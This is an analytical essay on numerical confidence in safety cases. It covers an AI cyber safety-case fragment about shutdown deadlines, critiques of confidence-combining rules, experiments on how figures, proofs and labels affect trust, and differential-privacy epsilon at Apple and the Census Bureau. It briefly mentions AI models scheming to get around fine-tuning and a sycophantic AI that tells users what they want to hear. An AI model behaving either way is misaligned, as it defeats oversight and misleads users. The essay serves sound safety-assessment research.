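Barrett and colleagues started from a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticise that template because it gives evidence but no argument for one claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues expanded this claim with hypothetical details and scored a fragment of the result.

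The fragment's claim is that if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appears, the company will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Its three subclaims are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five, and the company takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false. Each subclaim has one probability based on its evidence and another for its sideclaim. A further sideclaim is that no time passes between the three activities.

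Barrett and colleagues made up these inputs to illustrate the method:

- Detection has 0.6 for the evidence and 0.8 for the sideclaim, which multiply to 0.48.
- Updating has 0.9 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.81.
- Removal has 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.56.
- The sideclaim about delays has 0.8.

The product rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2 when they first present it. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. Zero is only the minimum confidence in the claim that these inputs guarantee, and it doesn't show that the company would fail.

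Raising the score to 95% would take extremely good inputs. With seven equal inputs, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so each input p must be about 99.3%. The sum-of-doubts rule allows a total doubt of 5%, or about 0.7% for each input, and so also requires about 99.3%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. These seven inputs also cover only one small fragment of a safety case. An argument with a hundred independent parts, each at 99.3%, would score about 50% under the product rule and 30% under the sum-of-doubts rule. Barrett and colleagues think the score for a finished version of their safety case could easily drop to zero.

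This is partly a result of the rules, which lower the total whenever a part with less than full confidence is added, even if the argument depended on that part all along. If the fragment doesn't mention delays between the activities, the score is 21.8%. Writing that assumption down and honestly rating it at 80% lowers the score to 17.4%, although the company is just as well prepared as before. A more thorough argument can therefore score lower than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method let assessors raise a figure by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce.

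Comparisons within one argument are more reliable than the overall score. Barrett and colleagues considered two defeaters, one based on past attacks that went unnoticed for many weeks and one based on managers' reluctance to follow the shutdown procedure. They supposed that refuting the doubt about detection would raise its input from 0.6 to 0.85, and the overall score from 17% to 25%. Refuting the doubt about shutdown would raise its input from 0.8 to 0.9, and the overall score only to 20%. A safety team could sensibly investigate detection first even if it put little trust in the 17% figure, although the ranking is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

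Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are useful for comparisons and "what if" questions but should not be trusted as absolute values. They still recommend the method for AI, because working out a figure improves the safety case. They would show executives deciding on a release the figure alongside ratings of the evidence, the argument and how far scientists agree.

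### A panel of language models

Many of the inputs concern future events for which nobody has data. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model that far stronger ones have since overtaken. They gave each copy a role, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The copies followed the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The process ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose estimates changed less between rounds.

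Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Users had posted them after the model's training data ended, and the answers had since become known. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber safety case. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, the objection that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Ten repeated runs produced similar figures.

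The Metaculus test supports using the panel for public events of the kind posted on forecasting sites. It doesn't show that 67% is the right figure for the doubt about shutdowns, because nobody has a set of settled safety claims to check such estimates against. The agreement between runs doesn't show this either, because all 50 copies learned from the same data and could make the same mistake. A newer model might well forecast better, but its safety estimates would be just as hard to check. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to remain on such panels for now, with or without help from AI.

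### Twelve techniques and nine counterexamples

Before anyone applied calculations of this kind to frontier AI, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center reviewed twelve techniques from fifteen papers in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five use Bayesian networks, which map how the probability of one claim depends on others. Six use theories of evidence that separate disbelief from mere lack of knowledge, and one uses weighted averages.

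Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the twelve techniques gives trustworthy results. Most of the inventors had offered a single example in which the answer looked plausible. One team had run an experiment in which 31 master's students judged steps in arguments, but it apparently used their answers both to set up its technique and to test it. Another team gave 21 safety experts a presentation and asked whether its technique would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that survey respondents often want to please the researchers, and that these experts had no data showing whether the technique improves accuracy.

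Graydon and Holloway then tried to make the techniques fail. They reused the inventors' examples, with similar weights and inputs, so that nobody could accuse them of misapplying a technique. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. This doesn't show that the other three are reliable, because two had no reproducible example and the example for the third had nothing suitable to vary.

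One of the nine comes from Ayoub and colleagues. It gives each claim a score for how sufficient its support is, another for how insufficient, and a third for uncertainty, and the three add up to 1. For a list of separate hazards it averages the scores, and the published example gives every hazard equal weight. Graydon and Holloway imagine a system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that engineers have eliminated the first 20, and each proof earns a sufficiency of 0.8. Fault analysis and testing give the last hazard 0.815. The average is

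(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801.

Suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20. The proof no longer shows what it was meant to show, so its sufficiency falls to 0.05 and its insufficiency rises to 0.9. The average becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

The technique still accepts the argument because sufficiency remains far higher than uncertainty, even though there is no good evidence that the system is safe from hazard 20. It also accepts the argument, with a score of 0.777, if all 20 proofs are correct but operating records show hazard 21 occurring far more often than its limit allows.

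With equal weights, a drop from 0.8 to 0.05 in the score for one of n hazards lowers the average by 0.75/n, so a failed proof is easier to miss when the list of hazards is longer. The product rule instead gives too low a total even when the argument is sound. If the sufficiency scores were probabilities, that rule would cut the total to a sixteenth when the proof failed, but the total for the sound version would already have been less than 1%.

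Another technique has the cruder flaw that its questionnaire about the list of hazards gives credit for having information on the compilers' competence, whatever that information shows. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could therefore earn top marks.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques when deciding whether to put a critical system into service without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They add that an untested number may be riskier than an untested judgement in words, because readers may trust it more. Many practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, for which Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners. Thirteen took a negative view of quantitative methods and one took a positive view.

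### Bloomfield and Rushby replace their rules

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. They say both rules always produce very low confidence in the main claim and largely ignore the structure of the argument. They attribute these problems to treating subclaims in probability as they are treated in logic, where all that matters is that every subclaim is true. But subclaims may cover different hazards or offer separate evidence for the same conclusion, and confidence should combine differently in each case.

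Their example of separate evidence concerns unreachable code, which should never run but which a fault might activate. Engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains none. They are 90% confident from static analysis, which examines code without running it. If the two methods miss problems independently, doubt remains only where both fail:

doubt = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

Confidence is therefore 99.5%, whereas the product rule would have given 85.5%. A second line of evidence now raises the score, as it should.

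The assessors then multiply by their confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the result is 0.995 × 0.9, or just under 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But the score is now lower than the 95% that testing gave alone, so an engineer could raise it by deleting the static analysis. This can't be right, because even if the two methods overlap completely, confidence should only fall back to 95%, which is what Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for overlapping evidence gives. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Their published example therefore repeats the problem of a more thorough argument scoring lower.

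For subclaims about separate hazards, the new method takes an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. If hazard A accounts for 60% of the risk, hazard B for 30% and everything else for 10%, and confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%.

Multiplying by 99% confidence that the list is complete gives 89.6%.

The choice of formula can matter more than the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several to the same three confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

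| How the three parts support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the danger | Take the average | 85% |
| All address the same doubts, so they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
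| Each gives independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the confidence formula, a 150-fold difference. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting the confidence figure into the same formula for overall risk that Ord and colleagues used. If a proof gives a tiny conditional bound, and nobody can rule out harm when the safety argument is wrong, the limit on overall risk could be 45% or 0.3% from the same three inputs. An assessor has to choose the confidence formula by judging how the parts of the argument relate, and a developer who wants approval has an incentive to favour the one that gives 0.3%.

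They also return to the AI fragment, where each activity depends on the one before. They conclude that multiplication is therefore the right choice and that 21.8%, which leaves out the sideclaim about delays, is exact. It is the exact chance that the company meets all three deadlines. But the company could miss a deadline and still finish within seven days, for example by taking two days to detect an attack, three to update the safety case and one to remove the system. So the chance of meeting the seven-day limit may be higher than 21.8%.

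### Does the new method escape the counterexamples?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect their own method. The arithmetic supports them in one case, where a technique based on Bayesian networks gave 90.0% confidence in a system's safety when assessors were 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86.4% when they were only 0.1% sure. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it, so the same change would reduce confidence in the system's safety from 89.9% to about 0.1%.

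Bloomfield and Rushby also answer the objection that average confidence depends on how finely an author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the author splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each justify less confidence than one large one. That reply works when the author splits the evidence, but when the author splits a claim, the ten narrower claims needn't be any less certain than the broad one. A better answer is that ten pieces of one hazard should share that hazard's original weight, which brings the average back to 72.5%. However, in the papers that Graydon and Holloway reviewed, every example that gave weights for hazards made them equal.

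Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to the case of the 21 hazards is weaker. They admit that their new formulas are also not very sensitive to one bad subclaim among many. They rely instead on the earlier review, in which assessors would never accept as true a subclaim with so little support and would stop to repair the argument before calculating anything.

That is a good reason to review first, but the review would catch the error, not the formula. If the reviewers notice the wrong premises in the theorem prover, they don't need a score to know that the proof is worthless. If they miss the mistake, they will enter the proof at 0.8 like all the others, and the total will look fine. Bloomfield and Rushby do claim a smaller benefit, that putting numbers on subclaims shows which ones reviewers accepted with less certainty. This is plausible, but the benefit comes from reading the separate figures,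 so a minister who receives only the total doesn't get it.

### Testing whether the figures are accurate

In a March 2026 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby repeat that the counterexamples do not apply to their method. Even if none do, that would only show that the method avoids some known mistakes. A method can avoid all of those mistakes and still assign 95% confidence to claims that turn out false a third of the time.

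Graydon and Holloway list what researchers would have to demonstrate about a technique for calculating confidence. Different people who apply the technique to the same argument should get similar results. That alone isn't enough, they note, because a technique that always reported "medium" confidence would pass. The results should also stay similar when different authors write acceptable arguments for the same system, and systems with higher confidence scores should have fewer accidents.

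A controlled experiment could cover the first two points. Several teams would each write a safety case for the same system, and assessors would score the cases independently. The researchers could also plant known flaws, such as a proof of the wrong property. To test Assurance 2.0, they could compare assessors who only review the argument and look for defeaters with assessors who also calculate confidence afterward. If the calculation didn't lead to better decisions about which systems to accept, the method's benefit would come from the review.

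Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report contains worked examples but no trial of this kind. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes another way to calculate confidence and illustrates it with one simple example, but it also includes no such trial.

A method for assessing confidence without probabilities still needs to be tested. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, keep the defeaters of Assurance 2.0 but mark each claim only as true, false or uncertain. They warn that probabilities may appear more precise than the underlying knowledge supports. Under their rules, a worthless proof for one of 21 hazards would stop the main claim from counting as true. But any unresolved doubt makes the main claim uncertain, so an AI system with one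 small gap in its evidence could get the same verdict as a system with fifty. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

Checking predictions against accidents would be harder than running an experiment. Researchers would need many safety cases that assessors had scored before release, and records of what happened afterwards. If assessors had assigned 99% confidence to each of 100 main claims, about one should turn out false, and five would suggest overconfidence. But companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, and accidents are rare. A false claim may also go unnoticed for years. For example, nobody will learn whether a company can take its AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack until such an attack happens.

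## Whether a number or a proof makes people trust a safety claim too much

A badly founded confidence figure does little harm if readers discount it, but Graydon and Holloway feared that readers would trust it more than a judgement in words. Psychologists have tested parts of this prediction, mostly on members of the public and with material such as sports forecasts, unemployment figures and investment advice.

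Most of these experiments measure whether trust goes up without comparing it with the claim's accuracy, which isn't enough to show false assurance. If a forecaster's predictions are better than most people's own guesses but most people ignore her, presenting her forecasts in a way that persuades more people to follow them improves their decisions. To show that people trust a claim too much, researchers have to change how they present it, keep the evidence the same, and compare people's trust with how accurate the claim is.

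### Exact figures as a sign of knowledge

Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, and two colleagues tested whether people take exact figures as a sign of confidence. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013), 187 students read people's answers to ten questions and estimated how confident each person had been. They judged someone who gave a distance as 2,611 miles to be more confident than someone who said 2,600. In a second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of goods and saw suggestions from audience members, some round, like $60, and some exact, like $63. When choosing who would advise them in later rounds, they preferred people who had given exact figures.

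That preference may be sensible, since someone who remembers a price tag might say $63, while someone with only a rough idea might say $60. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that more precise estimates made under uncertainty tended to be more accurate, and that precision carried information that people's stated confidence did not. But precision is easy to fake. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that Oppenheimer's team studied perceived confidence, not true expertise, and that a charlatan could add digits to look like an expert.

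Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, looked for a point at which extra digits make readers suspicious. They found none among their 195 participants, who gave more weight to more precise advice, though the relationship wasn't strong. Participants who followed the advice more closely also tended to rate its quality higher.

These results apply more to confidence figures than to a proved bound such as "one in a million", which is a round number. A figure like 89.6% looks measured, even if an assessor got the last digit by multiplying guesses.

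It may also matter who supplies the figure. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people to guess what a shop had paid for a DVD drive that it was selling for either $29.75 or $30. When the shop itself quoted the price, guesses were on average $4.70 below the exact price but $8.20 below the round one. The effect size, d, was 0.82. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. When people were told that a computer program had calculated the price, d was 0.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

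Zhang and Schwarz explain that listeners expect people, but not programs, to choose exact figures for a reason. A simpler explanation is that the program reported an average over three shops, and averages often come out at odd amounts, so the extra digits gave people no information. A proved bound partly resembles both a person's figure and a program's, since a program calculates it but a company decides to publish it. Zhang and Schwarz found in earlier work that precision loses its influence when the speaker seems self-interested. A regulator who remembers what the company gains from approval may therefore be less swayed by the figure than a shopper would.

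### Does a margin of error make readers more careful?

If people rely too much on a bare figure, an obvious remedy is to print the uncertainty beside it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested how this affects people's choices in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, sports fans predicted the results of upcoming games, saw a statistical model's forecast, and then chose which of the two to submit. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. Some fans saw only the model's best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others were also told that the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60.

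Adding the interval made people rely on the advice slightly more. The effect appeared in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven of them. The typical increase was about three percentage points.

In one study, the width of the interval made no difference. People followed an adviser 34.8% of the time without an interval, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a wider 95% interval. But the two intervals describe almost the same amount of uncertainty, so a careful reader should react to them in the same way. In Gaertig and Simmons's example, the 75% interval runs from 50 to 62 and the 95% interval from 46 to 66. This comparison therefore can't support their suggestion that people value the sign that an adviser has thought about uncertainty, and care less about how much uncertainty there is.

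The extra trust helped most of the participants. The models' forecasts were more accurate on average than the participants' own in every study where the researchers meant to give good advice, yet people usually rejected them. In the largest football study, with 3,842 people, the interval raised the share who followed the model from 30.4% to 33.1%, which was still too low.

One of Gaertig and Simmons's baseball studies comes closest to showing too much trust. Its 1,233 participants received advice from a human adviser whose predictions were in fact random. The interval extended nine hits either side of the prediction, just as it did around good forecasts in other baseball studies, so participants could not tell from it that this adviser was worse. Adding the interval raised the share of choices in which people followed the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%, even though their own guesses were more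 accurate on average.

Most of this increase came from the quarter of cases in which a participant's own guess lay outside the interval, where the interval raised the share who followed the adviser from 45.8% to 58.8%. Some of those guesses may have been even worse than the random advice, in which case switching would have helped. Another baseball study gave random advice to some participants and good advice to others. The interval had about the same effect on both groups, but the overall increase of 2.3 points could have been due to chance.

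The pattern is still a warning for regulators. An official who privately puts a risk at 1% may read a developer's estimate of between one in ten million and one in a million and decide that 1% must be wrong. If the developer's range leaves out the chance that the world model is wrong, the official's estimate could be more accurate.

### Ranges and warnings in words

Readers of government statistics also seem to take little notice of a numerical range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in all. In the first experiment, some people read only that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher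 or lower.

Over the four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by d = 0.15, and the sentence reduced it by d = 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people who produced the figure, while the sentence reduced it by d = 0.21. Supporters of quantified guarantees can take this as good news, since a developer who honestly reports a range will lose little trust. Critics can reply that people should trust a figure less after reading that it is uncertain. The experiments can't settle this because van der Bles and colleagues did not measure how much trust the figures deserved. The sentence also did not indicate how wrong the figure might be, so people may have been right to react more strongly to it than to the range.

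Two of the experiments suggest that people notice a range without thinking much about its size. In one, van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the range for some readers and doubled it for others, but the readers saw the figure as about equally uncertain. In the other, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The true fall might have been about a seventh of the stated one, but the range did not significantly reduce trust.

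The same range written as "±99,000" did reduce trust. Both versions give the same information, so if people really trust one more, they are responding to how it is written. However, neither version significantly reduced trust when van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with migration figures, so the difference may have been due to chance.

The BBC experiment used a real article reporting that unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some of the 1,531 participants also read that the new figure was between 3.7% and 4.1%. This range includes the old rate, so unemployment might not have risen. These readers saw the figure as less certain, but they did not trust it significantly less.

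Gaertig and Simmons found that giving a range slightly increased people's reliance on forecasts, while van der Bles and colleagues found that it slightly reduced trust in official statistics. The first study measured whether people chose to follow a forecast, and the second measured their opinion of a statistic. Neither study found that a range made people much more cautious. The conditions of a proof may be even harder to convey than a range, because they can't be expressed as a pair of numbers.

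*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who do well on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers tend to see a highly confident forecaster as incompetent, while people who do badly tend to see an expert. Regulators who reason carefully may therefore be wary of a claimed risk of one in a million. But the people who did well on the test accepted high confidence when the situation seemed to justify it, and a mathematical proof might seem to justify it.

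### Proofs and labels on AI systems

In the most direct test of how a proof affects trust, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (*Formal verification for robo-advisors*, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an online bank's adviser to invest. One group read nothing about checks on the bank's AI adviser, FinBot. Another read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified it. A third read that its "correct functioning" had been formally proven using mathematical methods, so it came with formal guarantees. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

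| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no check mentioned | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The proof did not increase trust, even though it was described in very sweeping terms. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof than without any check, but the amounts varied so much within each group that chance could easily explain the difference. Tausch and colleagues still see a hint that a proof affects behaviour without affecting stated trust. They plan a follow-up with real incentives and a fuller explanation of formal verification, because these participants risked no money and may not have known what a proof was.

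The one significant difference was that people who read about the proof felt they understood FinBot better than people who read about no check did. They had learned that someone had verified FinBot, but little about how it chose investments. If they understood it less well than they felt they did, this would be a form of false assurance, but Tausch and colleagues didn't test participants' understanding.

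Results affected trust much more than the proof did. Participants then read that FinBot or the human adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years, partly because of the market. Trust was far higher after a gain (d = 1.25). Past results are a poor way to judge a system whose failures are rare and severe. An AI system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 90% chance of having a clean record after ten years.

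FinBot's proof came without a number, unlike the privacy guarantees whose published figure, epsilon, researchers have tested on users. Another experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), also found that seals of approval on AI systems generally did not change trust. Trust increased only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Of the seals studied, participants understood those for formal verification least, but they wanted verification most. This should worry a regulator, because people who want a proof but don't understand it are in no position to ask what it covers.

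Other researchers have found large effects. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the first, people imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applications with an AI system. A "trustworthy AI" label raised their belief in the system's competence by about one point on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to use such a system by 1.1 points.

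The second experiment compared a plain label with one that also listed seven European guidelines for trustworthy AI. The list raised belief in MyJob's competence by another half a point. It told people more about what the certifiers had looked for but included no results. In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system had less confidence in the competence of an unlabelled one. If regulators react the same way, a company whose system suits a formal proof could gain an advantage over a rival whose system is just as safe but harder to model.

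These results don't show that people trusted MyJob too much, because MyJob is fictional and nobody can say how much trust it deserved. In the third experiment, the comparison group was told that its system had not received a label, so part of the gap may reflect suspicion of the unlabelled system rather than extra trust in the labelled one.

Findings also conflict on whether labels matter more when the stakes are high. Scharowski et al. (2023) surveyed 302 people for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* and found that labels had a stronger effect in high-stakes cases. De Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of labels between systems that screen applicants and systems that recommend music or television series.

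The wording of a label can affect how people feel about a system without changing how they judge its actions. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The two groups judged three driving-related scenarios similarly, but the people who had read about "trustworthy" AI credited the technology with more goodwill, which is irrelevant to whether a brake works. "Guaranteed safe" could have a similar effect, although they didn't test that phrase.

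Warnings may also change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that told users what they wanted to hear. Some users saw a label that disclosed this tendency, and others saw one that also described its effects. Both labels slightly reduced trust in the system's morals and performance (d between 0.11 and 0.18), but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. Officials could likewise acknowledge a caveat beside a safety figure and then make the same decision they would have made without it.

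### An experiment with regulators

Students, sports fans and online survey-takers differ from regulators, who have technical staff, time to read and the power to demand documents. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, in which the lay users viewed certification more favourably. Tausch and colleagues want to test professionals who buy robo-advisers for banks, and they expect that expertise might change the result. Expertise could lower trust, because experts are more likely to spot a missing assumption, or raise it, because experts know how much a real proof is worth and may give it more credit than the public does.

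A direct test would give regulators the same safety file, containing a proof, its assumptions and a report by outside reviewers, with one of three summaries. Suppose the developer has proved that the probability of serious harm is at most one in a million a year if the specification and world model are right, and the reviewers see a 1% chance that at least one is wrong. One group of regulators would read the conditional bound of one in a million. Another would read that the overall risk is at most about 1%. The rest would read "very low risk", a phrase people may understand differently. The regulators would approve the system, refuse it or ask for more evidence, and then write down their own estimate of the risk.

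A difference between the groups' decisions would show that the wording mattered, but not which group decided well. To find that out, researchers would need files of known quality, so they could start with sound files and plant a serious flaw in half of them, such as a world model that leaves out a known hazard. Suppose regulators who read "very low risk" approved 40% of both the sound and the flawed files. If those who read the conditional bound approved 60% of the sound files and 40% of the flawed ones, the bound would have helped them. If they approved 60% of the flawed files too, they would be trusting it too much.

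Two more groups would make the results more useful. One would read that the one-in-a-million figure came from tests, which would separate the effect of the number from the effect of the proof. The other would read the main assumptions in the same sentence as the bound. If that group caught more of the planted flaws, regulators would have an easy remedy.

The main obstacle is finding enough regulators. If each judged one file, researchers would need about 100 regulators per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 40% to 60%. To detect a rise of three percentage points, the typical effect in Gaertig and Simmons's studies, they would need about 4,000 per group. Asking each regulator to judge several files would help, but a realistic experiment could still miss a three-point rise.

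## Differential privacy: a proven guarantee with a published number

Companies and governments already give the public one kind of proven, numbered guarantee, called differential privacy. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, from a project based at Harvard, lists Google, Apple, the US Census Bureau and the Wikimedia Foundation among the users. Few of the people whose data these organisations handle will ever read the proof, and the public would be in much the same position with a proven bound on an AI system's risk.

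### What epsilon limits

Differential privacy works by adding randomness. Suppose a phone maker wants to know how many customers use a certain emoji without learning which ones do. Each phone takes the true answer, yes or no, and flips it with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), where e is about 2.718. At ε = 1 a phone flips its answer about 27% of the time, so a single "yes" proves little. The company can still estimate the total because it knows how often phones flip. If q is the probability of a flip and 40% of phones report "yes", the true share is about

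(0.40 − q) / (1 − 2q) = (0.40 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.54) = 28%.

The general definition compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, give the condition that a randomised method M must meet for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The emoji scheme meets the guarantee exactly. A phone reports "yes" 73% of the time when the true answer is yes and 27% of the time when it is no, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 2.7, or e¹.

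By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply the odds of D against D′ by at most e^ε. For example, a snoop might know every record in a medical database except one woman's, and think there is a 1% chance that hers shows a certain illness. The table shows the most that a published result could raise that estimate.

| Epsilon | Odds can grow at most | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
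| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 6 | 400 times | 80% |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | 99.999% |

These are worst cases. At ε = 16, a real snoop may still learn almost nothing, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to think so. The scale is also easy to misread because it is exponential. Raising ε from 1 to 16 multiplies the allowed growth in the odds by more than three million.

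There is no agreed point at which epsilon becomes too large. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (Laud and Pankova, 2019) argues that nobody can fix one in advance, because the right value depends on the data and the question. In the version of differential privacy the paper studies, changing the unit of measurement can change epsilon a thousandfold without changing the protection. The paper proposes translating epsilon into how much better an attacker could guess a particular fact about someone, much as the last column of the table does.

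The guarantee also does not cover what anyone can learn from general patterns. If a survey shows that nearly all the nurses in a town earn about the same, a neighbour can guess a nurse's salary whether or not the nurse took part.

### Apple's loss per item and loss per day

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some data about how customers used their devices. The device would add the noise, so that even Apple would not see the true data. Apple published no epsilon, either in its developer documents or on the screens that asked customers to opt in, although academics and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had asked for details.

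Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, reverse-engineered the software by reading its configuration files, changing the settings and watching what the computer prepared to send. They found that epsilon was 1 or 2 for each item of data, which is in the range that researchers typically use. But a device sends many items. If the noise in two reports is independent, their epsilons add up, because the first report can multiply a snoop's odds by up to e^ε₁ and the second by up to e^ε₂, for a combined factor of up to e^(ε₁+ε₂).

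| Type of data | Epsilon per item | Items allowed per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The allowance renewed every day, unused allowance carried over, and Tang and colleagues found no lifetime limit. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then lose 20 days' worth of emoji privacy in two days.

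The total of 16 overstates the daily maximum on Macs at the time. The links feature did not seem to work on them yet, so the real maximum was 6 a day. On iPhones it was 14, because their software allowed only one new word a day. Even 6 a day comes to 180 in a month, and e^180 has 79 digits. The permitted loss could also change without notice. In a test version of the next iPhone software, the daily figure had risen by at least 29.

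Apple had said publicly only that it limited the number of submissions in a period, attached no identifiers and periodically deleted data from its server. The lack of identifiers is a serious defence, because adding up the epsilons matters only if somebody can tell which reports came from the same person. Tang and colleagues left open how much this helps. Relying on it meant that customers had to trust Apple not to link their reports, though Apple had presented the technology as protecting their data even from Apple itself.

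The proof gave Apple's customers false assurance because it came without a published epsilon. They knew that Apple used a rigorous method but couldn't find out how much it protected them. Publishing "epsilon is 1 or 2" would have been accurate but would still have misled most of them, because they needed the total per day or per device.

### How the Census Bureau reached 19.61

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify a person. From 1990 to 2010, the bureau protected census tables partly by swapping some household records between areas, and it kept the details of the swaps secret. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy because faster computers and commercial databases had made it easier to pick out individuals in published tables.

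The Census Bureau tested the method on 2010 data and raised epsilon as it went. Its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget* (2021) gives the early settings, and its press release (2021) gives the final setting for the tables that states use to draw voting districts.

| Release | Epsilon, people | Epsilon, housing | Total | Odds can grow at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 times |
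| Test, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 200,000 times |
| Final, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million times |

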